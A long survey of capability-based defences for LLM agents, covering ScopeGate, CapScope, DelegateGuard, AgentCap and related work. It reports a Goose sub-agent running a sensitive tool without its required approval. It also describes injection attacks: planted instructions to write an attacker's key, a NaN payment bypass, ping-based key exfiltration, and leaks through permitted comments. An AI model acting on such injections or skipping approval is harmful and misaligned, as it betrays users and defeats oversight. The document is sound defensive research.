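In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` before it knows what the secret contains, so the code can't adapt to the contents. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the Lausanne group's next system, lets that function call a trusted local model, which reads the secret and writes more code. The compiler checks the new code under the same rule, so that code can't send the secret out either. On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA.

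ETAS, a new language, also checks the order of an agent's actions. Tan, Wang and colleagues (*ETAS*, 2026) designed it in response to failures such as one in the programming agent Goose, where a sub-agent ran a sensitive tool without the approval its parent needed. In ETAS, the rule `Approval.request >> Repo.apply` requires a program to request approval before it changes a code repository. The rule also covers sub-agents and practice runs that make no real changes. If the compiler can't tell whether a program will comply, a monitor checks the order while the program runs. The rule requires only the request, so the program needs a separate check that the person agreed. The tests covered whether ETAS enforces its rules, not how agents behave under attack.

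### Can models write code that passes?

Odersky and colleagues gave their models only instructions, a few examples and the compiler's error messages, although Miller had thought that code authors would need training to satisfy a strict checker. On customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, three models had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 per cent by writing Scala and 43.3 per cent by calling tools.

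In the customer-service tests, between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of programs had to be retried, usually only once or twice. Checking a program took less than a second. The retry rates are mainly evidence that models can write ordinary Scala, because the functions for looking up flights and orders returned plain values with no `Classified` wrapper, and typical mistakes involved missing values and dollar signs. The tasks with wrapped secrets are better evidence about capture checking. The models completed most of these tasks, but there were few of them.

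LACUNA's results vary much more. The compiler rejected 8.6 per cent of programs on a research benchmark and 22.4 per cent of those that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for retail customer service. It rejected 89 per cent of those that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, wrote for telephone support. DeepSeek solved 76 per cent of all the customer-service tasks with LACUNA and 90 per cent with ordinary tool calling, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par.

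Stronger models had little trouble with ELBA's type checker. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of 0.13 retries per run, and only 0.26 per cent of runs failed because the model couldn't produce a program that compiled. But even without an attack, turning on the policies reduced Opus 4.7's score from 18 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks. LIO applies those policies after the program has compiled, so a program can pass the type checker and still be blocked.

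## 2026: tests of permission checks in agent frameworks

Most developers use a framework such as LangChain, which supplies the harness, and give the model a list of tools rather than having their agents write typed programs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines what three frameworks check before they run a tool call. It audits the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents handle payments.

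### Offering a tool and allowing a call

All three frameworks let the developer choose which tools the model can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", although a capability here is only an entry in the model's list of tools. By default, none of the frameworks checks whether a particular call is allowed. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit also limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies.

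Checking an account ID's format doesn't ensure that it is the right account. Suppose a developer adds a tool that changes which account receives a shop's earnings. A malicious email can lead the model to enter `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and the framework accepts it because it is valid text. Tymshare's compiler had a similar weakness because its license covered every file in SYSX, regardless of who had named the file.

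Mellafe Zuvic tested permission checks in LangChain and LlamaIndex with a simulated shop. Each framework was given a call that a compromised model might produce, and both changed the account. Because the researcher wrote the call in advance, the test shows what the frameworks do with a bad call but not how often a model makes one. A companion benchmark by the same author gives a rough idea of how often this happens when an injection presents the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 19 per cent.

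Developers can add the missing check themselves. LangChain's *human in the loop* documentation describes an add-on that pauses calls to chosen tools until a person approves, edits or rejects them. The developer can also supply a test that uses a call's arguments to determine whether it needs review. This test runs again after the person has answered. If the result is now that no review is needed, the tool runs even if the person rejected the call.

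### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, checks every call against rules that the operator wrote. The tool must be on a list, and so must any sensitive argument, such as the account that receives a payment. Payments must stay below a set limit. If anything goes wrong during the check, ScopeGate refuses the call. No part of the rules may come from a model, because an injection that can change a call could then also change the rules.

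The tests began with 48 handmade attempts to get around the rules, for example with look-alike letters in an account name. One attempt exposed a bug in an early version of ScopeGate by giving the payment amount as NaN, a special value that means "not a number". ScopeGate checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, and because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, the payment went through. The corrected version checks that the amount is a finite number within the permitted range, and it stopped all 48 attempts.

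Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds, and told it why each call had failed. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Persuasion has little effect on a check against a fixed list of accounts. The list also makes the agent less useful, because the operator has to add a new supplier's account before the agent can pay that supplier. The main test for wrongful refusals used only ten harmless calls, so it is weak evidence of how often ScopeGate would wrongly refuse calls in practice.

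### CapScope's three rules

ScopeGate's rules apply to a whole application. When several agents share a job, rules broad enough for the whole job give each agent powers that only one of them needs. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, a harness for programming agents, to give each agent its own permissions.

CapScope creates permissions once, at the start of a task. A language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into an upper limit on the agents' permissions for the whole task. Text that the agents read later can't raise this limit, but a person can approve additions.

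CapScope derives a sub-agent's permissions when the orchestrating agent hands over a subtask. The orchestrator requests the permissions the sub-agent appears to need, and the harness drops any outside the ceiling. This is attenuation, but unlike in Miller's object-capability model, an orchestrator can grant permissions it doesn't hold. One that can only read files may still give another agent the right to change them, as long as the ceiling allows it.

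Under the invoke rule, the harness runs a tool call only if the agent that made it has a matching permission. Before comparing file paths, the harness follows links and resolves any `..`, which defeated Tenuo's simple path rule. It also splits compound commands, so permission to run the test program `pytest` doesn't cover a second command the model attaches to it.

### The runner and the patcher

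Suppose a developer asks an orchestrator to fix failing login tests. The ceiling lets agents read the project, change files in `src`, and run `pytest` and a type checker. The orchestrator allows one sub-agent, the runner, to read the tests and run `pytest`, and another, the patcher, to change the source code.

An attacker has planted a test file that, when the tests run, prints the note mentioned earlier about a changed signing key. The note tells the reader to put a new key, which the attacker knows, in `src/auth/keys.py`. The attacker could then forge logins.

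| What the runner proposes | One policy for the whole task | CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | allowed | allowed |
| Run the tests, which print the attacker's message | allowed | allowed |
| Write the attacker's key to `src/auth/keys.py` | allowed, because the repair requires changes in `src` | blocked, because the runner has no permission to write |

The runner can still mention the new key in its report. If the orchestrator accepts the report and tells the patcher to change the key, the patcher's permissions may allow the change.

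### Results from 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid an injection in one of five places: the README, a skill file (a set of reusable instructions), a code comment, the test output, or AGENTS.md, an instruction file that agents load automatically. The injections asked for plausible actions that the repair didn't need, such as running a project utility. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, always with the model Qwen3.5-flash. Every injected action left a mark on the disk, so the researchers could see whether it had run.

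| Rules | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of dangerous actions barely helped, because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of 75 runs under CapScope, so the low number is mostly due to the harness.

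Bouras and colleagues attribute the attacks that still succeed to mistakes in granting permissions. Sometimes a sub-agent receives more permission than it needs, such as the right to change a whole directory when its job involves one file. Sometimes the injected text influences the subtask that the orchestrator writes, and the sub-agent then receives the permission the attacker wants. In both cases the granted permissions cover the action, so the final check correctly allows it. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads before it delegates anything. This fits the second explanation, but the orchestrator also reads the README and the skill files, and no attack succeeded through those.

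CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two runs, the ceiling did not include permission to change the source code. In two others, the runner proposed the correct fix, but the orchestrator never passed the work to an agent that could make it. In the remaining three, CapScope fixed the bug but exceeded the time limit. It was slow partly because the model often repeated calls that the harness had refused.

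The permissions also don't stop an agent from using ordinary search commands to read files outside its permitted folders, or stop `pytest` from running whatever code the project contains. Bouras and colleagues recommend a sandbox for both. They didn't adapt their injections to CapScope. An attacker who knew the design would aim injections at the orchestrator to try to influence what it grants. The tests also left out attacks through file names. The model that sets the ceiling reads these names, and anyone who can add a file to the project can choose its name.

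### DelegateGuard and grants for a purpose

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) limits who may receive data as well as which tools an agent may use. Each grant names the agent that holds it, a purpose, the data tags, operations and recipients it permits, and how many more times agents may pass the authority on. A sub-agent's grant can't exceed its parent's in any of these respects. When the user cancels a task, the monitor revokes the original grant and everything derived from it, so a worker that resumes after the cancellation can no longer act.

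In the paper's example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator leaves the formatting to a worker. The worker's grant lets it use the confidential clauses to format the summary, with the user as the only permitted recipient. A clause planted in the contract instructs the worker to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside website. The worker may try, but the monitor blocks the transfer because the website isn't a permitted recipient.

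The purpose is the weakest of these limits because the agent states its own purpose with each action. A worker that follows an injected instruction can state the permitted purpose, which leaves the limits on data and recipients to stop the action.

### Why a permitted message can leak a secret

Sometimes the permitted recipient is the public. Suppose a worker reads a report about an unpublished security flaw and has permission to post review comments on a public code repository. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that their monitor, and any other that ignores the content and length of messages, can't prevent a leak here. The proof takes four steps:

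1. The worker's grant lets it post comments, so the monitor allows a harmless one such as "Please add a test for empty input."
2. The worker writes another comment with the same stated purpose, tags, operation and recipient, but this one describes the flaw.
3. The monitor sees exactly the same facts in both cases, so it has to give the same answer and allow the second comment too.
4. The attacker reads the public comment and learns the secret.

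The monitor must therefore either allow both comments or block both. This follows almost directly from the monitor's definition, but it identifies a leak that narrower grants can't prevent as long as the worker can still post comments.

Better tags would not separate the harmless comment from the harmful one. In DelegateGuard's tests, a compromised worker declares the tags on its own messages and can leave them off. FIDES would instead tag everything the worker writes after it reads the report, so both comments would have the same tag, and a policy based on tags would still have to treat them alike. The developer could restrict the worker to fixed answers, as Willison did with his email labels, but then it couldn't explain its objections and wouldn't be much use as a reviewer.

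### Attacks that stay within the grant

Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested 45 attacks that violated DelegateGuard's rules. DelegateGuard blocked them all, which shows only that the software follows those rules. They then wrote 26 attacks, most of which tried to do harm while staying within the granted permissions. Without a monitor, 18 of these leaked a secret. With DelegateGuard, three did, all through public code reviews. The same three also leaked a secret under a plain list of permitted recipients.

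In two other tests, DelegateGuard stopped all five workers that tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and all five that tried to send the wrong data to a permitted recipient. The list stopped none of them. A filter that searched messages for the secret text prevented every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check, with the filter only on channels that outsiders can see.

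In a longer test, agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. Leaks fell from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and all nine were again in code review.

The results depend heavily on the original grants, which come from templates that a developer writes. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside website to the grants "for convenience", 30 of the 45 simple attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked correctly throughout.

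### AgentCap issues a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and checks where the important arguments in a call came from. For each call the model proposes, a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token, and a gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call. In the sample policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must also have permission to look up the account balance.

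The recipient of the payment must appear in trusted text, such as the user's request. If a transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, the model may propose the payment, but AgentCap blocks it because the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text. A user can therefore name a new supplier, whereas under ScopeGate an operator would first have to change a list. If the policy protects email recipients in the same way, AgentCap also blocks a message to Bob when his address appears only in the meeting notes, even if the address is genuine.

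Unlike CaMeL, AgentCap lets the model read everything, so the agent can change its plan as it learns more. But its tokens are less flexible than macaroons. When an agent passes authority to a sub-agent, it can shorten the token's life or reduce the number of calls, but it can't narrow access from a folder to one file.

Each agent also has a trust score, which starts at 0.8. A refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal call closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refused call lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and by the paper's formula the agent then needs 79 normal calls before it can send money. An attacker might therefore be able to stop the agent from paying the user's bills by provoking a refused call, even if the attacker couldn't steal money.

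Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 949 attacks and on 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
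| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78 per cent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, well above CaMeL's published score for the same model. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks. Although they fixed the policies before the tests and included no rules for particular attacks, they knew all 97 tasks the agent would face. A company can't know everything its staff will ask for, so the policies would probably reduce task completion more in real use.

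Some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o only made the agent write something false or harmful, which AgentCap isn't designed to prevent. The others exploited gaps in the policies, such as an argument not marked as sensitive or a field not marked as untrusted. If people who had studied the benchmark left such gaps, a company with hundreds of tools would probably leave more. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer, because the rule for deletion required a permission that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time. The program doesn't yet check for arguments and fields that the policy writer forgot to mark.

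### Comparing the four designs

| System | What it checks | Who writes the permissions | Did the attacks adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | the tool, sensitive arguments and the amount | the operator | yes, for 40 rounds with one model |
| CapScope | which agent is acting, and the file or command | a model proposes them, and ordinary code checks and limits them | no |
| DelegateGuard | the agent, purpose, tags, operation, recipient and earlier grants | a developer, through templates | partly, because the researchers wrote some attacks to fit its rules |
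| AgentCap | the agent, purpose, earlier steps and the origin of sensitive arguments | a developer, by hand | no |

The results of these studies can't be used to rank the systems, because each team used different tasks, models and attacks, and three of the four relied mainly on tests they had made themselves. Such tests are good at finding bugs, as the NaN payment showed, and can also compare two versions of one system. For example, CapScope and the task-wide policy faced the same injections with the same model, and the gap between 3 and 33 successful attacks is too large to be due to chance.

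These tests are much less useful for estimating how often a real attack would succeed. Even if ScopeGate's 29 refused calls had been a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 10 per cent, and the sample wasn't random, because one model produced all the calls in one series of attempts. A larger test doesn't always help. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran DelegateGuard on 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron, and it made no mistakes. But the monitor never reads an email's text, so, as they acknowledge, this mostly tested whether the software could handle the volume.

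### When the attacker knows the defence

AgentCap's test was large and used public benchmarks, but its attacks came from a fixed set. Filters had also scored well against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues beat most of those filters by adapting their attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that checks on actions could be overrated for the same reason. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

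Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack on Progent, which limits an agent's tool calls with rules that a language model writes and can update during the task. Their injection described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, hoping the model would loosen the rules. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, carried out 25.8 per cent of ordinary attacks without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. Progent withstood the adapted attack, which succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time, but the lower figure also suggests that the attack was weak. Its milder wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

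There is some evidence that rules chosen by a model are easier to attack. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), a study of agents based on diffusion models, compared fixed and adapted injections and concluded that fixed ones "substantially understate the threat". Adapted attacks succeeded in about 10 per cent of its banking tests when a language model chose the agent's rules, and in none of the other three groups of tests.

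In November, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) called the Progent experiment the only published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces a policy. That overlooks Mellafe Zuvic's 40 rounds, but two small experiments are still very little evidence. Toyoda and colleagues add that a check can only apply to actions that pass through it, and that an agent often has other ways to act.

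*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven attacks on real products, which its authors chose as representative. The attacks show what permission checks would and wouldn't have stopped. By the paper's count, six involved an agent with more power than it needed, and all eleven let information flow somewhere it shouldn't have.

One of the eleven involved Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out but allowed `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. An injection in a code file made the agent read a secret key and ping an address containing it. To look up that address, the user's computer sent a query containing the key to a server the attacker controlled. A rule that limited the address as well as the command, as ScopeGate limits accounts, would have stopped this attack, which a rule that checked only the command's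 name would have allowed.

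## Which older ideas were reused and who was cited

In CaMeL the word "capability" means a data tag, in CapScope a rule that the harness stores, in AgentCap a signed token, and in Endo an object reference. Finding out what each design took from the older tradition therefore requires looking at how its capabilities work as well as what they are called. Citations give some evidence of where the ideas came from.

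### Four kinds of capability

In the strict sense, a capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. Its holder can narrow the access it grants and pass it on, and nobody can use the resource without one.

| What the designers call a capability | Names and authorises at once | Can't be forged | Holder can narrow it and pass it on | Nothing works without it |
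|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data tag (CaMeL) | no | yes, because the interpreter attaches it | no | no, because programs call tools by name |
| Entry in a permission table (CapScope, ScopeGate) | no | yes, if the model can't edit the table | partly in CapScope, no in ScopeGate | yes, for calls that the harness checks |
| Signed token (macaroons, Tenuo's warrants, AgentCap) | partly | yes | yes, but AgentCap can only reduce the lifetime and number of calls | yes, if every tool demands a token |
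| Object reference (Endo, Cloudflare's bindings, TACIT) | yes | yes | yes, at least within one program | yes, but TACIT programs can request access by name |

Data tags do a different job, so failing three of the four tests doesn't make them worse protection. Tran-Truong and colleagues present DelegateGuard as a complement to label-based systems, not a replacement. In their account, labels restrict where data may move, while capabilities also specify who holds the authority, for what purpose, and how far it may travel.

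Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor (software that checks each request against stored rules) "rather than an object-capability system", because entries in its permission table never leave the harness and the agent still names files with strings. They took attenuation, the narrowing of permissions, from the older capability tradition, but in CapScope the harness does the narrowing.

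A signed token names a resource, but a program can also use that name without the token, so something has to match the right token to each request. In AgentCap, the policy engine does this by issuing a token for each call it approves. The token mostly carries that approval to the gateway, so AgentCap is also partly a permission table.

CapSeal's handles resemble positions in Dennis and Van Horn's C-list, but an agent can't pass one on, because each handle works only in the session that requested it.

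Object references pass all four tests most clearly. Odersky and colleagues list requirements for TACIT that closely match two of these tests. Capability safety means a program can't forge a capability or hide its need for one. Capability completeness means every effect that matters for safety requires a capability, apart from effects such as errors, which TACIT contains while the program runs. Odersky and colleagues also expect the design to let an agent give a sub-agent part of its authority, with the compiler rejecting any code that exceeds that part, but they left a full test for later.

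### Rows, keys and objects

The word "capability" caused confusion long before language models. In 2003, Miller and colleagues identified three arrangements that people called capabilities, and named them rows, keys and objects. A row is a list of everything one program may do. A key is something a program holds and presents to gain access. An object capability is a reference, and a program uses it or passes it on by sending a message.

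Most of the agent designs fit this scheme. CapScope's tables are rows. The agent doesn't select an entry when it acts, so its authority is still ambient within its row. Macaroons are keys, like the signed certificates in SPKI, the 1990s system that Miller and colleagues used as their example. Endo's references are objects. Data tags don't fit the scheme, which supports Miller's later complaint about CaMeL's use of the word "capability".

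Anyone with a key can give a copy to anyone else, whereas an object can pass a reference only to another object that it can already reach. Miller and colleagues concede that two common criticisms of capabilities, that they spread without control and that nobody can revoke them, are true of keys in their scheme, though not of objects. A macaroon in a model's context can therefore spread without control, a weakness that Tenuo's warrants largely avoid.

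Karp (2026), in *Comparing capability systems*, classified capabilities again for a Decentralized Identity Foundation working group that is specifying how to delegate permissions to and between AI agents. He divided them into object references, opaque tokens and certificates. An opaque token is a string with no readable structure, so to narrow its permissions, the holder normally has to exchange it for a weaker one. The holder of a certificate can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. Miller replied that the access model is a separate question from the technology that implements it, and he placed macaroons next to certificates.

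Karp also considered caretakers, which work with any kind of capability. He worried about their overhead, and that it would be hard to know in advance which ones to build, since agents work out their strategy as they go. But he added that an agent might be able to write any caretaker it needs, as Endo's agents can. The working group had already decided to use capabilities, and Karp expected it to choose the zcaps certificate format.

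### What the reference lists contain

The next table shows whether Willison's 2023 post on the Dual LLM pattern and five papers from 2026 cite Dennis and Van Horn's paper, Hardy's story, any work by Miller, or Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey. For the five papers, it covers the complete reference lists. The 1975 survey set out the principles of least privilege and complete mediation, which means checking every access. The last column covers information-flow research from before language-model agents.

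| Work | References | Dennis and Van Horn | Saltzer and Schroeder | Hardy | Miller | Older information-flow research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, Dual LLM post, 2023 | no list | no | no | no | no | no |
| Odersky and colleagues, TACIT, 2026 | about 80 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Jin and colleagues, CapSeal, 2026 | 34 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Mellafe Zuvic, ScopeGate, 2026 | 17 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
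| Bouras and colleagues, CapScope, 2026 | 23 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentCap, 2026 | 20 | no | no | yes | no | no |

All five papers cite at least one of the four capability sources. Only Bouras and colleagues cite all four, and they are also the ones who say their system is not an object-capability system.

A missing citation is weak evidence that a researcher didn't know the older work. Odersky and colleagues don't cite Hardy, but they very probably know his compiler example, because they cite *Capability Myths Demolished*, which discusses it at length. Short papers leave out some references, and researchers often cite a recent work that already contains the older idea. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, for instance, credit macaroons for credentials that a holder can narrow.

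Citations can also be inaccurate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao write that capabilities were introduced to deal with confused deputies, and cite Hardy. But Dennis and Van Horn had described capabilities 22 years before Hardy's paper, which has the more careful subtitle "why capabilities might have been invented". Jin and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens as work on enforcing capabilities with hardware, but its title, *Reasoning about object capabilities with logical relations and effect parametricity*, suggests that it is about methods of proof.

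The papers in this group cite older information-flow research less often. Only Odersky and colleagues cite any, a 2003 survey by Sabelfeld and Myers. Bouras and colleagues cite FIDES and other recent agent designs instead, as do Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao. Tran-Truong and colleagues, whose paper is not in the table, draw on Dorothy Denning's model of security classes and the flows permitted between them.

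The table's one blog post and five papers are too few to establish a trend, though they suggest that citation grew between 2023 and 2026. Blog posts also don't usually include reference lists, and the sample contains nothing from 2024 or 2025. Bouras and colleagues point to at least one system from that gap, Bastion, which Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy presented in 2024. It gives an agent a typed capability that exposes only permitted commands, and a verified type checker then checks the agent's program.

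Searches for the older names and terms turn up at least ten more papers from 2026 that cite capability research or the confused deputy. These include *Ring-0 by Default*, *AuthorityLens* and *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, which all cite Hardy. The searches can't show how common such citations are, because they miss papers that never use the old terms.

### Borrowing with credit

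Some of the other papers explicitly acknowledge earlier work. *AgenticOS* (2026) presents an operating system for agents as "not a security model invented from scratch". It credits the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS, the Unix extension Capsicum, and CHERI, which builds capabilities into hardware. It adds the requirement that each capability specify the task it serves as well as the resource. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on both capability and data-labeling research, citing Henry Levy's 1984 book on capability computers and Myers and Liskov's work on labels for private data.

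A paper can credit an older idea and still change it. The model of authority in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) "descends from object-capability theory", and the paper cites Miller, Hardy and macaroons. To prevent confused deputies, the architecture limits an agent to actions that everyone in the chain of delegation is allowed to take. In Hardy's compiler example, this rule would protect the billing records, but it would also seem to stop the compiler from recording its statistics during a user's run, because the user has no right to write to the statistics file. Hardy's solution avoids this problem by using a separate capability for each file.

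*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) credits Dennis and Van Horn, Saltzer and Schroeder, CapDesk and EROS. It describes classical systems as trusting a program to hold its own credentials and narrow them for others, which in its account a language model should not be trusted to do. This contrast is doubtful because classical systems also confined untrusted programs, which could misuse only the authority they held and pass it only to programs they could reach. The contrast is fairer for a program that has to hold several capabilities at once, since an injection can cause a model to pick the wrong one.

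*Right to History* (2026) credits Dennis and Van Horn for its capability model, but it defines a permission table. Each agent has a set of name patterns and permitted actions, and the system rejects any request that matches none of them. An agent can receive a temporary grant, which must stay within the issuer's own permissions. This restriction is attenuation, but the agent still refers to everything by name.

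### Borrowing only the word

CaMeL takes the word "capability" from capability security, but the way its tags work comes from earlier work on tracking data flow. In April 2025, Willison praised CaMeL for relying on "tried-and-proven concepts from security engineering" and gave capabilities and data-flow analysis as his examples. CaMeL does use data-flow analysis, but its tags are capabilities mainly in name.

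In the phrase "capability gating", Mellafe Zuvic uses "capability" to mean a tool's place on a menu, which is close to the POSIX sense. Miller and colleagues point out that one POSIX capability lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer, because the scheme has a fixed list of powers and can't single out one file. A tool menu is similarly coarse. Mellafe Zuvic borrows the argument from older work, crediting Saltzer and Schroeder for complete mediation and Hardy for the confused deputy, and disclaims being the first to propose checking each call.

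### Independent arrival

Independent reinvention is hardest to show, because it requires evidence that the designers didn't know the older idea. Some likely-looking cases don't meet that standard. Varda had designed a capability protocol years before Cloudflare's bindings, which could otherwise pass for a reinvention by engineers who wanted to save tokens. IronCurtain resembles OpenSSH because Provos worked on both.

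The Dual LLM pattern is a better candidate for independent reinvention. Willison took his definition of the confused deputy from Wikipedia and never mentioned capabilities as the remedy, but his pattern uses variable names that partly resemble entries in a capability list (C-list).

But Willison also borrowed existing terms. He presented "confused deputy" as a term of art in information security, and he called the hidden text "tainted", a word from information-flow research, without citing a source for it. It is unclear from the post whether he knew about capability systems and thought them irrelevant, or had absorbed some of their ideas without remembering where they came from. He could plausibly have come up with the variable names independently, but only his own account could settle that.

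*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) cites his post alongside older sources, including Dennis and Van Horn, Hardy, and Capsicum. Newer designs are starting to be cited too. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites Odersky and colleagues as well as the older EROS.

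## Older lessons that agent systems have not applied

Most agent designs so far reuse capability-security mechanisms, such as unforgeable references and attenuation. Builders of older systems also learned practical lessons about how to grant and revoke authority, but the most widely used agents only partly follow them.

Suppose a user types "summarise the first-quarter report and send it to Bob" to an assistant connected to a company drive, a mailbox and a web browser. The assistant's tokens give it access to every file the user can open and let it read and send the user's mail, and its browser uses every account the user is logged in to. The task requires only one file and one message to Bob. But an attacker who can edit the report has added instructions for any assistant that reads it to send the user's letters from the bank to an outside address.

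### Let the user's choice be the grant

*Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) compares two ways of controlling a program. Under "security by admonition", the program starts with broad access, and the computer warns the user or asks for confirmation when something looks risky. Under "security by designation", the program starts with very little access, and the user's ordinary actions both tell it what to do and give it the access to do it. Attaching a file to an email works this way, because choosing the file also gives the recipient permission to read it.

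Yee objected to warnings because the computer lacks information about what the user would accept, so it has to guess when to show one. The more a program can do beyond what the user wants, the more often those guesses are wrong. The program also determines when the prompt appears, and the user may not know at that moment why it needs the access. People who see frequent prompts learn to dismiss them. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro also complained about security dialogs that ruin usability, and argued that a program should receive the right amount of authority at the right time.

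Yee's remedy for files works like a powerbox and would not change what the user sees. The user picks a file in the usual dialog box, and the application receives an open handle to that file instead of the file's name. Yee proposed the same approach for email, where choosing a name from the system's address book would give the application a "mail handle" that can send messages only to that address.

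CapDesk and Polaris handled files this way. Of the 24 people who tried the early version of Polaris, 20 found it comfortable enough for their daily work.

In the example, the user would attach the report and pick Bob from an address book, and the harness would turn those two choices into handles. The attacker's paragraph could still lead the model to try to write to an outside address, but the model would have no handle for that address.

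Claude Code applies this lesson to folders. According to Anthropic's documentation, one of its modes lets the agent edit files in the working directory without asking, and checks that a link doesn't redirect the edit outside that directory. In auto mode, the classifier trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session began, but treats any repository the agent adds later as external. The user's choice of a folder therefore gives the agent some access, much as choosing a file in a file dialog would.

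The choice limits reading less than writing. An optional setting makes Claude Code ask before recognised file-reading commands read anything outside the working directories. For most other risky actions, Claude Code relies on admonition, and either a person or the classifier decides.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. This fits Yee's argument about context, since a plan is easier than a single request to compare with what the user asked for. But users may also reject a plan because it is bad engineering, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

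Approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to a less restrictive mode but does not limit the agent to the files and commands in the plan. A harness built on designation would turn the approved plan into a list of grants. CapScope does nearly this, but a model predicts the grants from the request.

Permission prompts can also lead people to grant far too much access. By June 2026, 5 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules that were effectively as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

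Yee acknowledged that designation has limits. Someone who clicks a link in an email forged to look like it came from their bank never chose the address behind the link, so the computer can't treat the click as a grant of authority to that address. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to deal with whatever the accountant wants hasn't chosen the specific actions the agent would need authority to take.

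### Prepare to revoke before granting

A user who grants access may later want to revoke it. *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (Redell, 1974) showed why this is hard to arrange after access has been granted. Suppose program A gives program B a copy of its capability for an object X. This works well while A trusts B. If A later wants to reduce B's access, it can send B a weaker capability, but B still has the old one and may have passed copies to other programs.

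Redell considered several repairs. A could search B's memory and weaken every copy, but B might move the copies during the search, and some might already be elsewhere. The system could forbid copying, but then B couldn't pass the capability to a program it calls, which would make the capability almost useless. The owner of X could change X's internal identifier, but that would cancel every capability for X at once, including those held by programs that had not misused them. Replacing a leaked API key has the same effect today, because every program that used the old key stops working.

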